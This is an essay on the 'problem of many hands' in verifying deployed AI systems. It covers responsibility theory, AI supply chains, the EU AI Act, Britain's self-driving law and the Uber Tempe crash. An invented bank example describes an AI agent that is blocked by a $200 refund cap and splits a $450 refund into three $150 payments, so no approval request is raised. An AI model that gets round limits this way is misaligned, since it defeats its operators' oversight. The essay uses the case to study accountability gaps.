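# The problem of many hands in verifying deployed AI behavior

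## What the problem of many hands is, and who the hands are in an AI system

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome that many people or organizations helped produce. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, in an article about government officials. Other writers have since found it in oil spills, bank failures, climate change and software.

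The problem of many hands arises in artificial intelligence because several organizations usually build and run an AI product together. One company trains the underlying model, another may run it on its servers, and a third builds a product on it. A bank, a hospital or a government office then offers that product to the public. Each organization can check its own part and report the result honestly, but those checks together do not verify the system. Verification means producing evidence that the system, as it actually runs, behaves as intended, and it may be that no organization is responsible for doing this.

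### Thompson on officials and their excuses

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by holding either the person at the top responsible for everything below (the hierarchical model) or the organization and everyone in it responsible together (the collective model). Thompson thought both models distort the idea of responsibility.

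Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) describes the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure. In political organizations the leader typically suffers little, and the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops there. Holding only the organization responsible treats its members as all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson does not object to fining organizations, but he objects to stopping at the fine, because individuals still bear many of the consequences and still have to carry out the reforms. He also worries that sanctions give nobody a reason to act better next time if they punish people who could not have prevented a harm and spare people who could have.

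Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which he judged by two criteria. Under the causal criterion, the person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome. Under the volitional criterion, the person must have acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of Thompson's book, notes that the causal test is deliberately weak, because a person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. Many people meet this test, and the volitional criterion then separates them by degree. Dobel cites the case of Abe Beame, mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis. Thompson did not blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor, but did assign him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because Beame had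 earlier served as the city's controller and budget director.

Thompson's argument in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) draws much of its force from examining excuses one at a time. One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Inside an organization this is often true, since staff are interchangeable. But if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible substitute, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adjusts the causal test so that an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present.

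Ignorance excuses people only if they were neither negligent nor deliberately uninformed. An oil company executive can be responsible for a safety step that a drilling crew skipped, even without foreseeing that particular step, if strong incentives to finish fast made skipped steps probable. When an official says "I had no choice", it usually means that the official did not choose the range of options. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they could still have required more spending on safety.

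Thompson's advice on describing outcomes matters a good deal for AI. Even if no individual is responsible for "the environmental harm from the spill", someone may well be responsible for "the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling this well". Similarly, "nobody repeated the test after the supplier changed the software" points to particular people in particular companies, while "the AI made a mistake" doesn't identify anyone.

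Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, also separates moral responsibility from compensation: one official can be more responsible than another without owing proportionately more in damages. A person's blame does not shrink just because more people share it. Thompson concedes, however, that the harm can still exceed anything the individuals did, even after an investigator has blamed each of them as much as is fair. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys cases of this kind, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash, in which identifiable people were responsible but their joint responsibility, on leading theories, does not cover all of the harm.

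### Gaps, voids and fragments

Philosophers of technology have shifted the question from which individuals are guilty to how a group distributes responsibility. Van de Poel and Zwart, quoted in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, loosely describe the problem as one of allocating individual responsibility in collective settings. A stricter definition from the same line of work requires a gap in the distribution of responsibility that is morally problematic. Some gaps are harmless. If lightning burns down a barn, for example, nobody is to blame, and there is nothing wrong with that. Whether a gap is a problem depends on why people wanted to distribute responsibility, whether to punish fairly, compensate victims or prevent the next accident.

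Whether a group has a problem of many hands also depends on the sense of "responsibility". Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for something that has already happened, and the problem arises when something has gone wrong and nobody can establish who is responsible. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something happens or is prevented, and the problem arises when a group needs to get something done and no member has the job of doing it. A group can have either problem without the other. For example, a court may easily decide which company must pay for an accident, even though no company had a duty to look for the fault beforehand.

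Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been "too quick" to announce backward-looking gaps. People who claim that a collective harm leaves no individual responsible have seldom traced how each person's conduct connects to the result. Braham and van Hees use game theory to trace these connections. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, acted in a way that was a causal factor in the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

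For causation they use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set." Suppose all five members of a committee vote for a harmful policy that needs three votes to pass. On a simple but-for test, no single vote caused the policy to pass, because it would have passed without that vote. But in any set of three votes, each vote is necessary, because the other two would not be enough. Each vote is therefore a necessary element of some sufficient set, so each voter is a cause of the policy and is responsible for it.

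Genuine voids exist. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is morally responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. The example also bears on the forward-looking question, because a phone call the day before would have removed the void, but neither friend had the job of making it.

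The same paper identifies a second pattern that looks more common, fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. For example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature. Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures in which no single participant can force any outcome, the only way to guarantee that there are no voids is to allow fragmentation.

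That result applies to a chain of AI suppliers, because no company in the chain can dictate everything the product does. Even a good allocation of blame will therefore probably be divided, with one firm answerable for the model's behavior and another for the tools around it. The reply to Thompson is also weaker for these suppliers, because the proofs assume that participants know what options everyone has and what each combination of choices will produce. Companies that buy software services from one another often know neither.

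### From teams of programmers to chains of suppliers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended Thompson's problem to computing in 1996. Teams and companies write software, and their programs often contain components written by others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument. Her argument adopts Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and fault, and it identifies four barriers to accountability. Many hands obscure who caused a harm. People treat "bugs" as unavoidable, so nobody seems to be at fault. People blame the computer itself. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them in their license terms. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients in six overdose accidents. Cooper and colleagues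 conclude that machine learning raises all four barriers further.

In Nissenbaum's account, a vendor still collected the components and shipped a finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that developers now build much software from services that other companies run, and that each supplier keeps control of its component after the sale. In one of their examples, a vendor sells universities exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. The university deals with the vendor, but Amazon controls the system that does the recognition. If that system performs poorly on some group of faces, every product that relies on it has the same fault.

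So typically no one company has overall control of the chain, and none can see all of it. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see who is involved or what they do. They suggest that a company may have little understanding of firms only one or two steps away. The chain can also change from one use to the next, since the output of one service may determine which service receives the data after it. European data protection law divides responsibility similarly. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that several parties can be responsible for one chain of data processing, but it does not typically hold a party responsible for stages before or after the part it influences.

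The paper's most important point for verification, which it makes only briefly, is that statistical guarantees that hold for each component may not hold for the assembled system. Evaluating the whole system is also difficult if each supplier tested its part against different threats. A customer may learn of a problem only after noticing odd behavior, and may then struggle to work out where in the chain it started. Cobbe and colleagues use the structure of the industry and examples to show that such failures are possible and to give reasons to expect them, but did not measure how often they occur.

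The number of organizations involved is easier to estimate. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers and searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. From more than 13,000 documents, they extracted a network of about 9,700 organizations, of which about 4,500 appear more than twice. Public documents leave out private deals, and coverage is densest around the large model providers, so the map probably misses many of the smaller firms that build and use AI products.

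The problem of many hands arises whether or not an AI system could itself be a moral agent, a question that occupies much of the philosophical writing on AI and responsibility. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes gaps in responsibility to fragmented institutions, where engineers, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users all have a part and nobody has specified who answers for what.

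### Five roles and five ingredients

Five roles are enough to describe most deployed systems. The developer is the organization that trains the AI model. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access through an endpoint, a network address where it serves a named model. The integrator builds a product on the model by adding instructions, data and tools. The deployer uses that product on real people or tasks. The auditor is an outside party that examines a system or an organization and reports on it.

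One company can fill several of these roles. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. Some cloud companies train models, host them and also sell finished applications. When one company fills every role except the auditor's, the problem of many hands still arises among its teams and managers, much as Thompson first described it among government officials.

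The system's behavior depends on five things, and different parties control them. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. The serving software is what the host uses to run the weights. The instructions are the standing text that describes the model's job. The tools are functions the model can call, such as a search or a payment. The data are everything else that reaches the model while it works, including customer records, policy documents and the conversation so far.

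To get a reply, the integrator's program joins the instructions, the tool descriptions, the relevant data and the customer's message into one long text and sends it to the endpoint. The serving software breaks the text into short pieces, passes them through the weights, and gets a probability for every piece that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. If the reply is a request to use a tool, the integrator's program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to get another reply.

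A change to any ingredient can therefore change what the system does. The developer may release new weights, the host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, the integrator may reword an instruction, and the deployer may upload a new policy document. Each change may be an improvement by the standards of the party that makes it, but a test of one combination gives direct evidence only about that combination. Three versions of each of the five ingredients in a year would make 3⁵, or 243, possible systems under the same product name.

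### The bank's refund rule

In an invented example, a bank offers its customers an AI agent that answers questions and corrects mistaken charges. The bank has one firm rule, which is that the agent must never refund more than $200 in total on a customer's claim without human approval. A software firm built the agent, wrote the rule into its instructions, and built a refund tool that rejects any single payment above $200 without staff approval. The model comes from an AI lab, and the software firm reaches it through a cloud company's endpoint. An audit firm reviews the arrangement once a year.

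All five parties have done some checking, and all five report truthfully.

| Role | What the party truthfully reports | What its check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the AI lab) | The model followed a business's instructions in 98% of test conversations. | The tests used other instructions and did not include the bank's refund tool. |
| Host (the cloud company) | The endpoint served the named model all year and was available 99.9% of the time. | The host has never heard of the refund rule. |
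| Integrator (the software firm) | On a test copy of the agent, all 500 requests for refunds above $200 went to a human. | The firm ran the test in March, before the host changed its serving software. |
| Deployer (the bank) | Staff answered every approval request within five minutes. | The bank did not look for large refunds that had produced no request. |
| Auditor (the audit firm) | The bank has a written refund policy, a manager in charge of it and complete test records. | The auditor read documents and did not run the agent. |

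In July the host moves to cheaper serving software. The model's scores on general tests barely change, but in long conversations it now reacts a little differently when a tool rejects a request. A customer asks for a refund of a $450 charge, the refund tool rejects the payment, and the agent issues three refunds of $150 instead. The tool has worked as its builders designed it. No approval request reaches the staff, so the bank's record of prompt answers stays perfect. The agent has broken the rule even though every line in the table is still true.

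The numbers in the reports are also weaker evidence than they seem. A 98% success rate is good for a model in general but too low for a rule that contains the word "never." If the bank receives 10,000 claims above $200 in a year, a system with that rate would fail on 200 of them. The integrator's 500 passes are better evidence, but 500 independent trials without a failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That would still allow up to about 60 failures a year, and the result applies to the system as it was in March.

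The rule could be tested directly with ordinary methods. Someone would send claims above $200 to the agent in the exact configuration that customers use, including long conversations, insistent customers and claims that the agent could split. They would then compare the payments in the bank's ledger with the log of approvals, and repeat the test after any change to one of the five ingredients.

Nobody in the example is well placed to do this. The bank is beyond the developer's accountability horizon. The host carries the traffic but does not know the rule and cannot see the ledger. The integrator knows the rule but cannot see the ledger either, and the host did not announce its change. The bank knows the rule, has the ledger and has the most to lose, but its supplier's test report appears to settle the matter, and it has no way of learning that the host has changed anything. The auditor examines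 only what its contract lists. The result is a verification gap, which is a behavior of the whole system that somebody ought to check but that no party has the duty, access and incentive to check. Some parties in the example have one or two of the three.

Once the money has gone, the backward-looking questions probably have answers. Thompson's criteria would pick out the people at the host who changed the software without notice, and the people at the bank who never compared the ledger with the log. Those answers would come late and in fragments. What the system lacked in July was a forward-looking duty, on somebody, to see to it that the test took place. There are five main views about who should carry that duty, or what could stand in for it:

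- One named party should answer for the whole system. Thompson's own later proposal, which he called design responsibility, is an ancestor of this view.
- Each party should verify what it controls.
- Outside auditors should do the verifying.
- Technical tests should replace trust between companies, so that a customer can find out for itself what an endpoint is running.
- Liability will make someone verify, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to look for it first. Nissenbaum argued in 1996 for strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without any proof of fault.

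## The view that one named party should answer for the whole system

All five reports in the bank example were true, but nobody had the job of testing the refund rule on the running agent. The simplest remedy is to assign one party that job in advance and blame that party if it neglects the work. Thompson's 2017 essay makes the best philosophical case for this, and the European Union and Britain have each put a version of it into law.

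### Thompson's overseers

Thompson argues that people can still be responsible for the part of a harm that individual blame doesn't account for. Many disasters, he argues, come from the structure of an organization and its relations with other organizations. People can change a structure once they can see the damage it does. Those who have the knowledge and power to change it but fail to do so can be responsible even for very large harms.

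But trying to identify the designer of a bad structure after it fails mostly doesn't work, because many people shaped it over many years and some of them have left. Those who noticed the defect may have had no power to fix it, and those who had the power may not have known about it, although they usually should have. Thompson therefore turns to what he calls prospective design responsibility. Investigators first separate the structural defects behind a failure from the mistakes that individuals made. The organization then names people or groups to monitor the structure and to make or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, everyone knows who was supposed to be monitoring it, however many people contributed to the failure.

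Thompson thinks this requires new offices, not just another line in existing managers' job descriptions. He admits the irony that his cure for many hands is more hands, though "with more precisely defined responsibilities." Adding another person to do the same work as everyone else makes it harder to tell who caused a failure, but an overseer does different work and answers for a separate omission, either not having looked or not having repaired what was broken. At the bank, that omission would be failing to arrange for the software firm to hear about changes at the host. It is small and specific enough for Thompson's ordinary tests of responsibility, and one person would be responsible for it.

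Thompson's example of an inquiry that names no one is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. It interviewed hundreds of people, published a 567-page report and recommended changes at the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, but it declined to judge any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds this reasoning understandable, but he argues that an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials.

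The argument suits AI systems because someone can be appointed to watch the structure from now on without first settling who was to blame for the past. It fits less well where Thompson wants overseers to be independent as well as knowledgeable, since a company is not independent of a product it sells. It also fits less well because a government can appoint an overseer for its own agencies, but nobody has the same authority over the bank, the software firm, the cloud company and the AI lab. Their overseer could be appointed only by contract or by law.

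### The "provider" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Each high-risk system has a "provider", normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. In a chain of suppliers, the provider is usually the integrator, because the duties attach to the finished system. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

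Article 25 deals with what happens when other companies get involved. Under the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies may still divide the obligations differently by contract.
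- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains how these conditions apply in practice. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably becomes the provider when its HR department uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates.

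A company can change a system's purpose without any technical work on the model. If it licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants by their CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what the tool is for. The bank would also become the provider of a high-risk system if it told its refund agent to score loan applicants. But the refund agent as it stands is probably not high-risk, and if it isn't, these rules would not oblige anyone to answer for the $200 limit.

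Once another company takes over as provider, the original one stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate closely with its successor. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

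The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes for it must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. When the AI is a safety component in a regulated product and carries the product manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider.

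The 2026 amendments also made companies subject to fines for breaching the cooperation duty or the written agreement requirement. For a large company, the maximum fine for either breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 25 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the purposes listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The amendments moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same two dates. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place.

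The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on sale by that date. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years with the same design without anyone owing a provider's duties for it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

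### The self-driving entity in Britain

Britain has applied the same idea to one kind of product, self-driving vehicles. Section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges the government to ensure that every authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The words "at all times" matter for verification because a duty that ended at the sale would not cover later changes to the car's software.

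The law firm CMS, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, describes this entity as responsible for the way the vehicle drives. The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) set out the standard that authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the entity breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer loss, damage or "annoyance", the minister can order redress. Ordinary injury claims go to insurers under an earlier law, and product liability is separate.

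The part of the Act headed *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024) defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who sits in the vehicle, in a position to take control, while an authorized self-driving feature drives. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. For vehicles without a user-in-charge, the Act creates a licensing regime for operators. So even this Act names more than one party, which is close to what Thompson recommended.

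The British method has an advantage over the European one because authorization establishes who is responsible before the vehicle drives itself on the road. Under the AI Act, a company may become the provider through its later conduct without noticing. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that licenses a general assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to compare job candidates. He thinks it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. If the threshold is low, many ordinary employers will have become providers.

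The British scheme, however, has no track record yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but its provisions on the user-in-charge did not take effect then, and much of the detail is left to secondary legislation. Maílis Carrilho, in a summary updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. It is also uncertain how far the model would apply to other AI. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation of machines such as self-driving cars usually relies on testing and certifying the technology before anyone uses it. Those tests are specific to the activity, while an AI agent that plans its own steps and calls other software is a general-purpose technology.

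### What the named party cannot see

Reed and colleagues also raise the main objection to this approach, which is that putting the full burden on any one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model to a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, though harm occurs in the setting they adapt it for. The business that uses the system understands that use best, but may never hear about failures that someone further up the supply chain found.

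They give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the business at the end of the chain. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential, a supplier may have created it without realizing, or it may arise only when several companies' technologies interact in use. Article 25's written agreements help a good deal with the first of these, but they can't make a supplier disclose a risk that nobody knows about. The bank's trouble in July was an interaction between new serving software, a refund tool and long conversations. The cloud company had no document describing this interaction, but it could have told its customers that the software was changing, which would at least have given the software firm a reason to repeat its test.

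The AI Act is weakest on notice of that kind. Schnurr finds little in it about how companies in a chain should tell each other about modifications. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, and it is unclear whether providers must watch for modifications themselves. A firm that sells access to a general system to many customers could hardly monitor every use.

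The contracts may not cover every supplier either. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), describes a provider that gets its model through a cloud company. The provider has a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the model's developer or with whoever supplied the data used to adapt the model. AI agents make this harder because they can call outside services, such as search engines, while they run. The operator of such a service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and is unlikely to sign an agreement with every provider whose agent calls it.

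A company can also take on the provider's duties with very little help. If a developer has ruled out high-risk uses and a customer builds a hiring tool anyway, the customer becomes the provider and the developer owes it no cooperation under Article 25(2). Schnurr considers it unclear whether the developer might still owe something as a supplier, since the written-agreement rule has no matching exemption. The Article 25(2) exemption is reasonable from the developer's side, because a company that never meant to sell hiring software shouldn't have to support it. But it denies the named provider access in the cases where that provider knows least about the model.

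The hardest case for this view is Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, where every system has a provider and every provider has complied. System A scores patients' risk before surgery. System B advises on anaesthetic doses, more cautiously for patients A scored as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate, with looser alarm limits for those scored as low-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges. A's provider then retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The original assessment allowed for such updates, so this is probably not a substantial modification.

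But a given score from A now describes a different group of patients from the one on which the makers of B and C validated their systems. C may get worse at spotting trouble even though nobody has changed it. Four companies each answer for one system, but the Act does not clearly make anyone answer for the whole pathway, so the verification gap is now there. The hospital could answer for the pathway, since it chose to connect the four systems and can see its own patients' outcomes. It would then need to know about every update to A and have the right to retest B and C before the update goes live.

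Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but add duties for suppliers according to each one's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and ability to prevent harm. That seems right but incomplete, because dividing the duties again raises the question of who checks the combined system.

### The person nearest the accident

Another objection is that responsibility may fall on the wrong person if nobody assigns it carefully. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) observed that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. Safety researchers call much the same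 position a "liability sink".

The case most often discussed is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her at about 40 miles per hour. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. Several people and organizations had removed or omitted a safeguard that might have saved her.

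| Who | What they had switched off or left out | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's engineers | They disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system drove. They made that system wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. They did not provide for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. | No charges |
| Uber's managers | They cut the crew from two operators to one, rarely reviewed recordings of operators at work, and had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. | No charges; in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on the company's part |
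| The state of Arizona | It did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads. | None |
| The operator | She looked at her phone instead of the road. | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own safety system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

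Elish's concept fits this case only in part. Watching the road was the operator's job, she could have braked, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. By Thompson's standard, managers who leave one person alone to watch such a machine should expect lapses of that kind. The operator and people with far more control over the car were all at fault, but only she was convicted.

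The crash is also evidence against the idea that distributed knowledge is always the obstacle. Uber had built the driving system, chosen which of Volvo's safeguards to disable, written the operators' procedures and recorded the operators at work. It had the access it needed and the power to stop testing. If a law had made Uber answerable for the car's driving before testing began, the company might have examined the combination of one operator, a delayed reaction and no backup brake.

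Britain's new Act might not protect a test driver in the same position as the operator in Tempe. Its protection for the user-in-charge covers authorized vehicles with an authorized feature, and a prototype with a safety driver meets neither condition.

### A name with access and the power to stop

Defenders of this view can accept most of these objections and reply that naming a party achieves little on its own. The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Thompson likewise assigns blame for a bad structure to those with the knowledge and power to change it. On this view, if the named party lacks knowledge or control, it should be given what it lacks, or someone else should be named.

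That would give the bank a few specific rights. It would learn of changes to the serving software before they took effect. It could run test claims through the exact configuration its customers use and see the agent's tool calls alongside its own ledger. It could also switch off the refund tool immediately, without the consent of the software firm or the cloud company. Without that last right, the bank could discover the split refunds in July and have to let them continue while its suppliers discussed who was at fault.

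The AI Act gives providers some control over the systems they answer for. It gives a new provider access for testing in some cases, and it obliges providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the rules. It gives them much less control over upstream suppliers. A small integrator that dislikes a cloud company's update can complain or leave, but leaving may take months.

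Someone still has to write down who does what. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) offer a method for this from safety engineering in *What's my role?* Its basic statement is "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and the occurrence is a decision, action or omission, marked with an asterisk if it is the AI's. Each statement must also specify the kind of responsibility. Ryan and colleagues distinguish role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position, from causing an outcome, being legally liable for it and deserving moral blame.

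They then link the statements to the tasks and resources involved, and look for faults in the links. Their method adapts earlier work on human operators, in which analysts used a list of prompts to check whether each responsibility in such a model was unassigned, duplicated or not communicated, and whether someone might carry it out early, late or never. The exercise might produce the following for the refund rule.

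| Task | Who has it in July | What the task requires | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce changes to the serving software | Nobody | A list of affected customers | Unassigned |
| Repeat the refund test after a change | The software firm | Notice from the cloud company | Not communicated, so never done |
| Compare payments with approvals | Nobody | The bank's ledger and the approval log | Unassigned |
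| Switch off the refund tool in an emergency | The bank and the software firm, each expecting the other to act | Control of the tool | Duplicated |

The table narrows the choice of named party but doesn't settle it. A bank that accepted the role would have to take on or assign all four tasks, and could use the third column to see what to demand from its suppliers before signing. The duplicated task shows that naming two parties for a task can be as harmful as naming none, if each relies on the other to do it.

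Ryan and colleagues applied their method retrospectively to the Tempe crash and prospectively to an AI tool that predicts complications in patients with diabetes. They wanted to show how choices during development can place risk on the people who later operate a system. The two examples show that engineers can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety in a long chain of suppliers, so they model only the key relationships. Someone has to know enough about the whole chain to identify those relationships, and in the diabetes example it is hard to say who that would be.

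## The view that each party should verify what it controls

A single named party often can't see enough of a system to check it, so it seems natural to leave each check with the organization that can already do it. The AI lab would test the model, the cloud company its serving software, and the software firm the agent, while the bank would check how its staff and customers use the product. The supplier duties that Reed and colleagues propose, which depend largely on knowledge and control, are a version of this view.

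Dividing verification this way is efficient, because a developer that finds a flaw in a model can fix it once for everyone, while a thousand customers working separately would each have to find it, and most couldn't fix it. It is also fair by Thompson's standard, since nobody has to answer for something they could neither know about nor change. And supply chains differ so much that one fixed list of duties would suit few of them. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, therefore advises British policymakers to learn how the different chains work and to assign distinct duties to the appropriate party in each.

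The EU's AI Act already gives developers of general-purpose models some duties of this kind. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give information to the firms that adapt it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer has to document known biases in its training data, but it doesn't have to predict how the risks created by a bank in Frankfurt will differ from those created by a bank in London, and it probably couldn't. A developer can therefore do everything within its control and still leave the risks specific to each bank unchecked.

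### Where engineers draw the line

The view also relies on people recognizing what they control. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about questions that engineers are meant to consider under responsible-AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. Participants often thought these questions lay outside their power, their skills or their job. They didn't deny that harm was possible, but they almost always thought someone outside their team should deal with it.

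Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of splitting software into parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s, mostly with good reason, because nobody could build a large system while keeping all of it in mind. But programmers who are used to ignoring the inside of other people's code can start to ignore other people as well, including those who will use the product.

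One engineer assembled a machine-translation demo from open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it was an open-source project. He didn't check the translations for bias, because people looked at the demo's performance numbers, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He placed the final responsibility on the client that put the service to use. Each of these positions is reasonable by itself, but nobody checks for bias if the client expects its supplier to have done so.

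The same thing happened inside companies. A researcher who regularly talked to customers thought he might have something useful to add to an ethics assessment, but filling it out was the engineers' job. Other teams gave contractors the paperwork, including the model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and limits.

Some participants had more influence over later uses than this suggests. One team removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?). Another participant's company canceled a customer's contract after news reports about the customer's use of its software. These suppliers already had some control, and they used it after someone decided that the matter was their responsibility. This complicates a rule that assigns duties according to control, because engineers will tend to put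 the boundary at the edge of their own module if they decide for themselves where their control ends.

Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward:

- **Divide the work more clearly.** Companies would keep modularity, but a model card would travel with the model and each company would add what it knows. Engineers, salespeople and lawyers would each have their own parts to fill in. Someone with authority beyond any single module, probably a manager, would have to decide who fills in what.
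- **Strengthen the interfaces.** Companies would write duties into their contracts, and customers would ask suppliers harder questions, so that information travels up the chain as well as down.
- **Give up modularity.** Developers would build each system together with the people it affects. In one health project in North Carolina, this took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones, and the product was a patient intake form.

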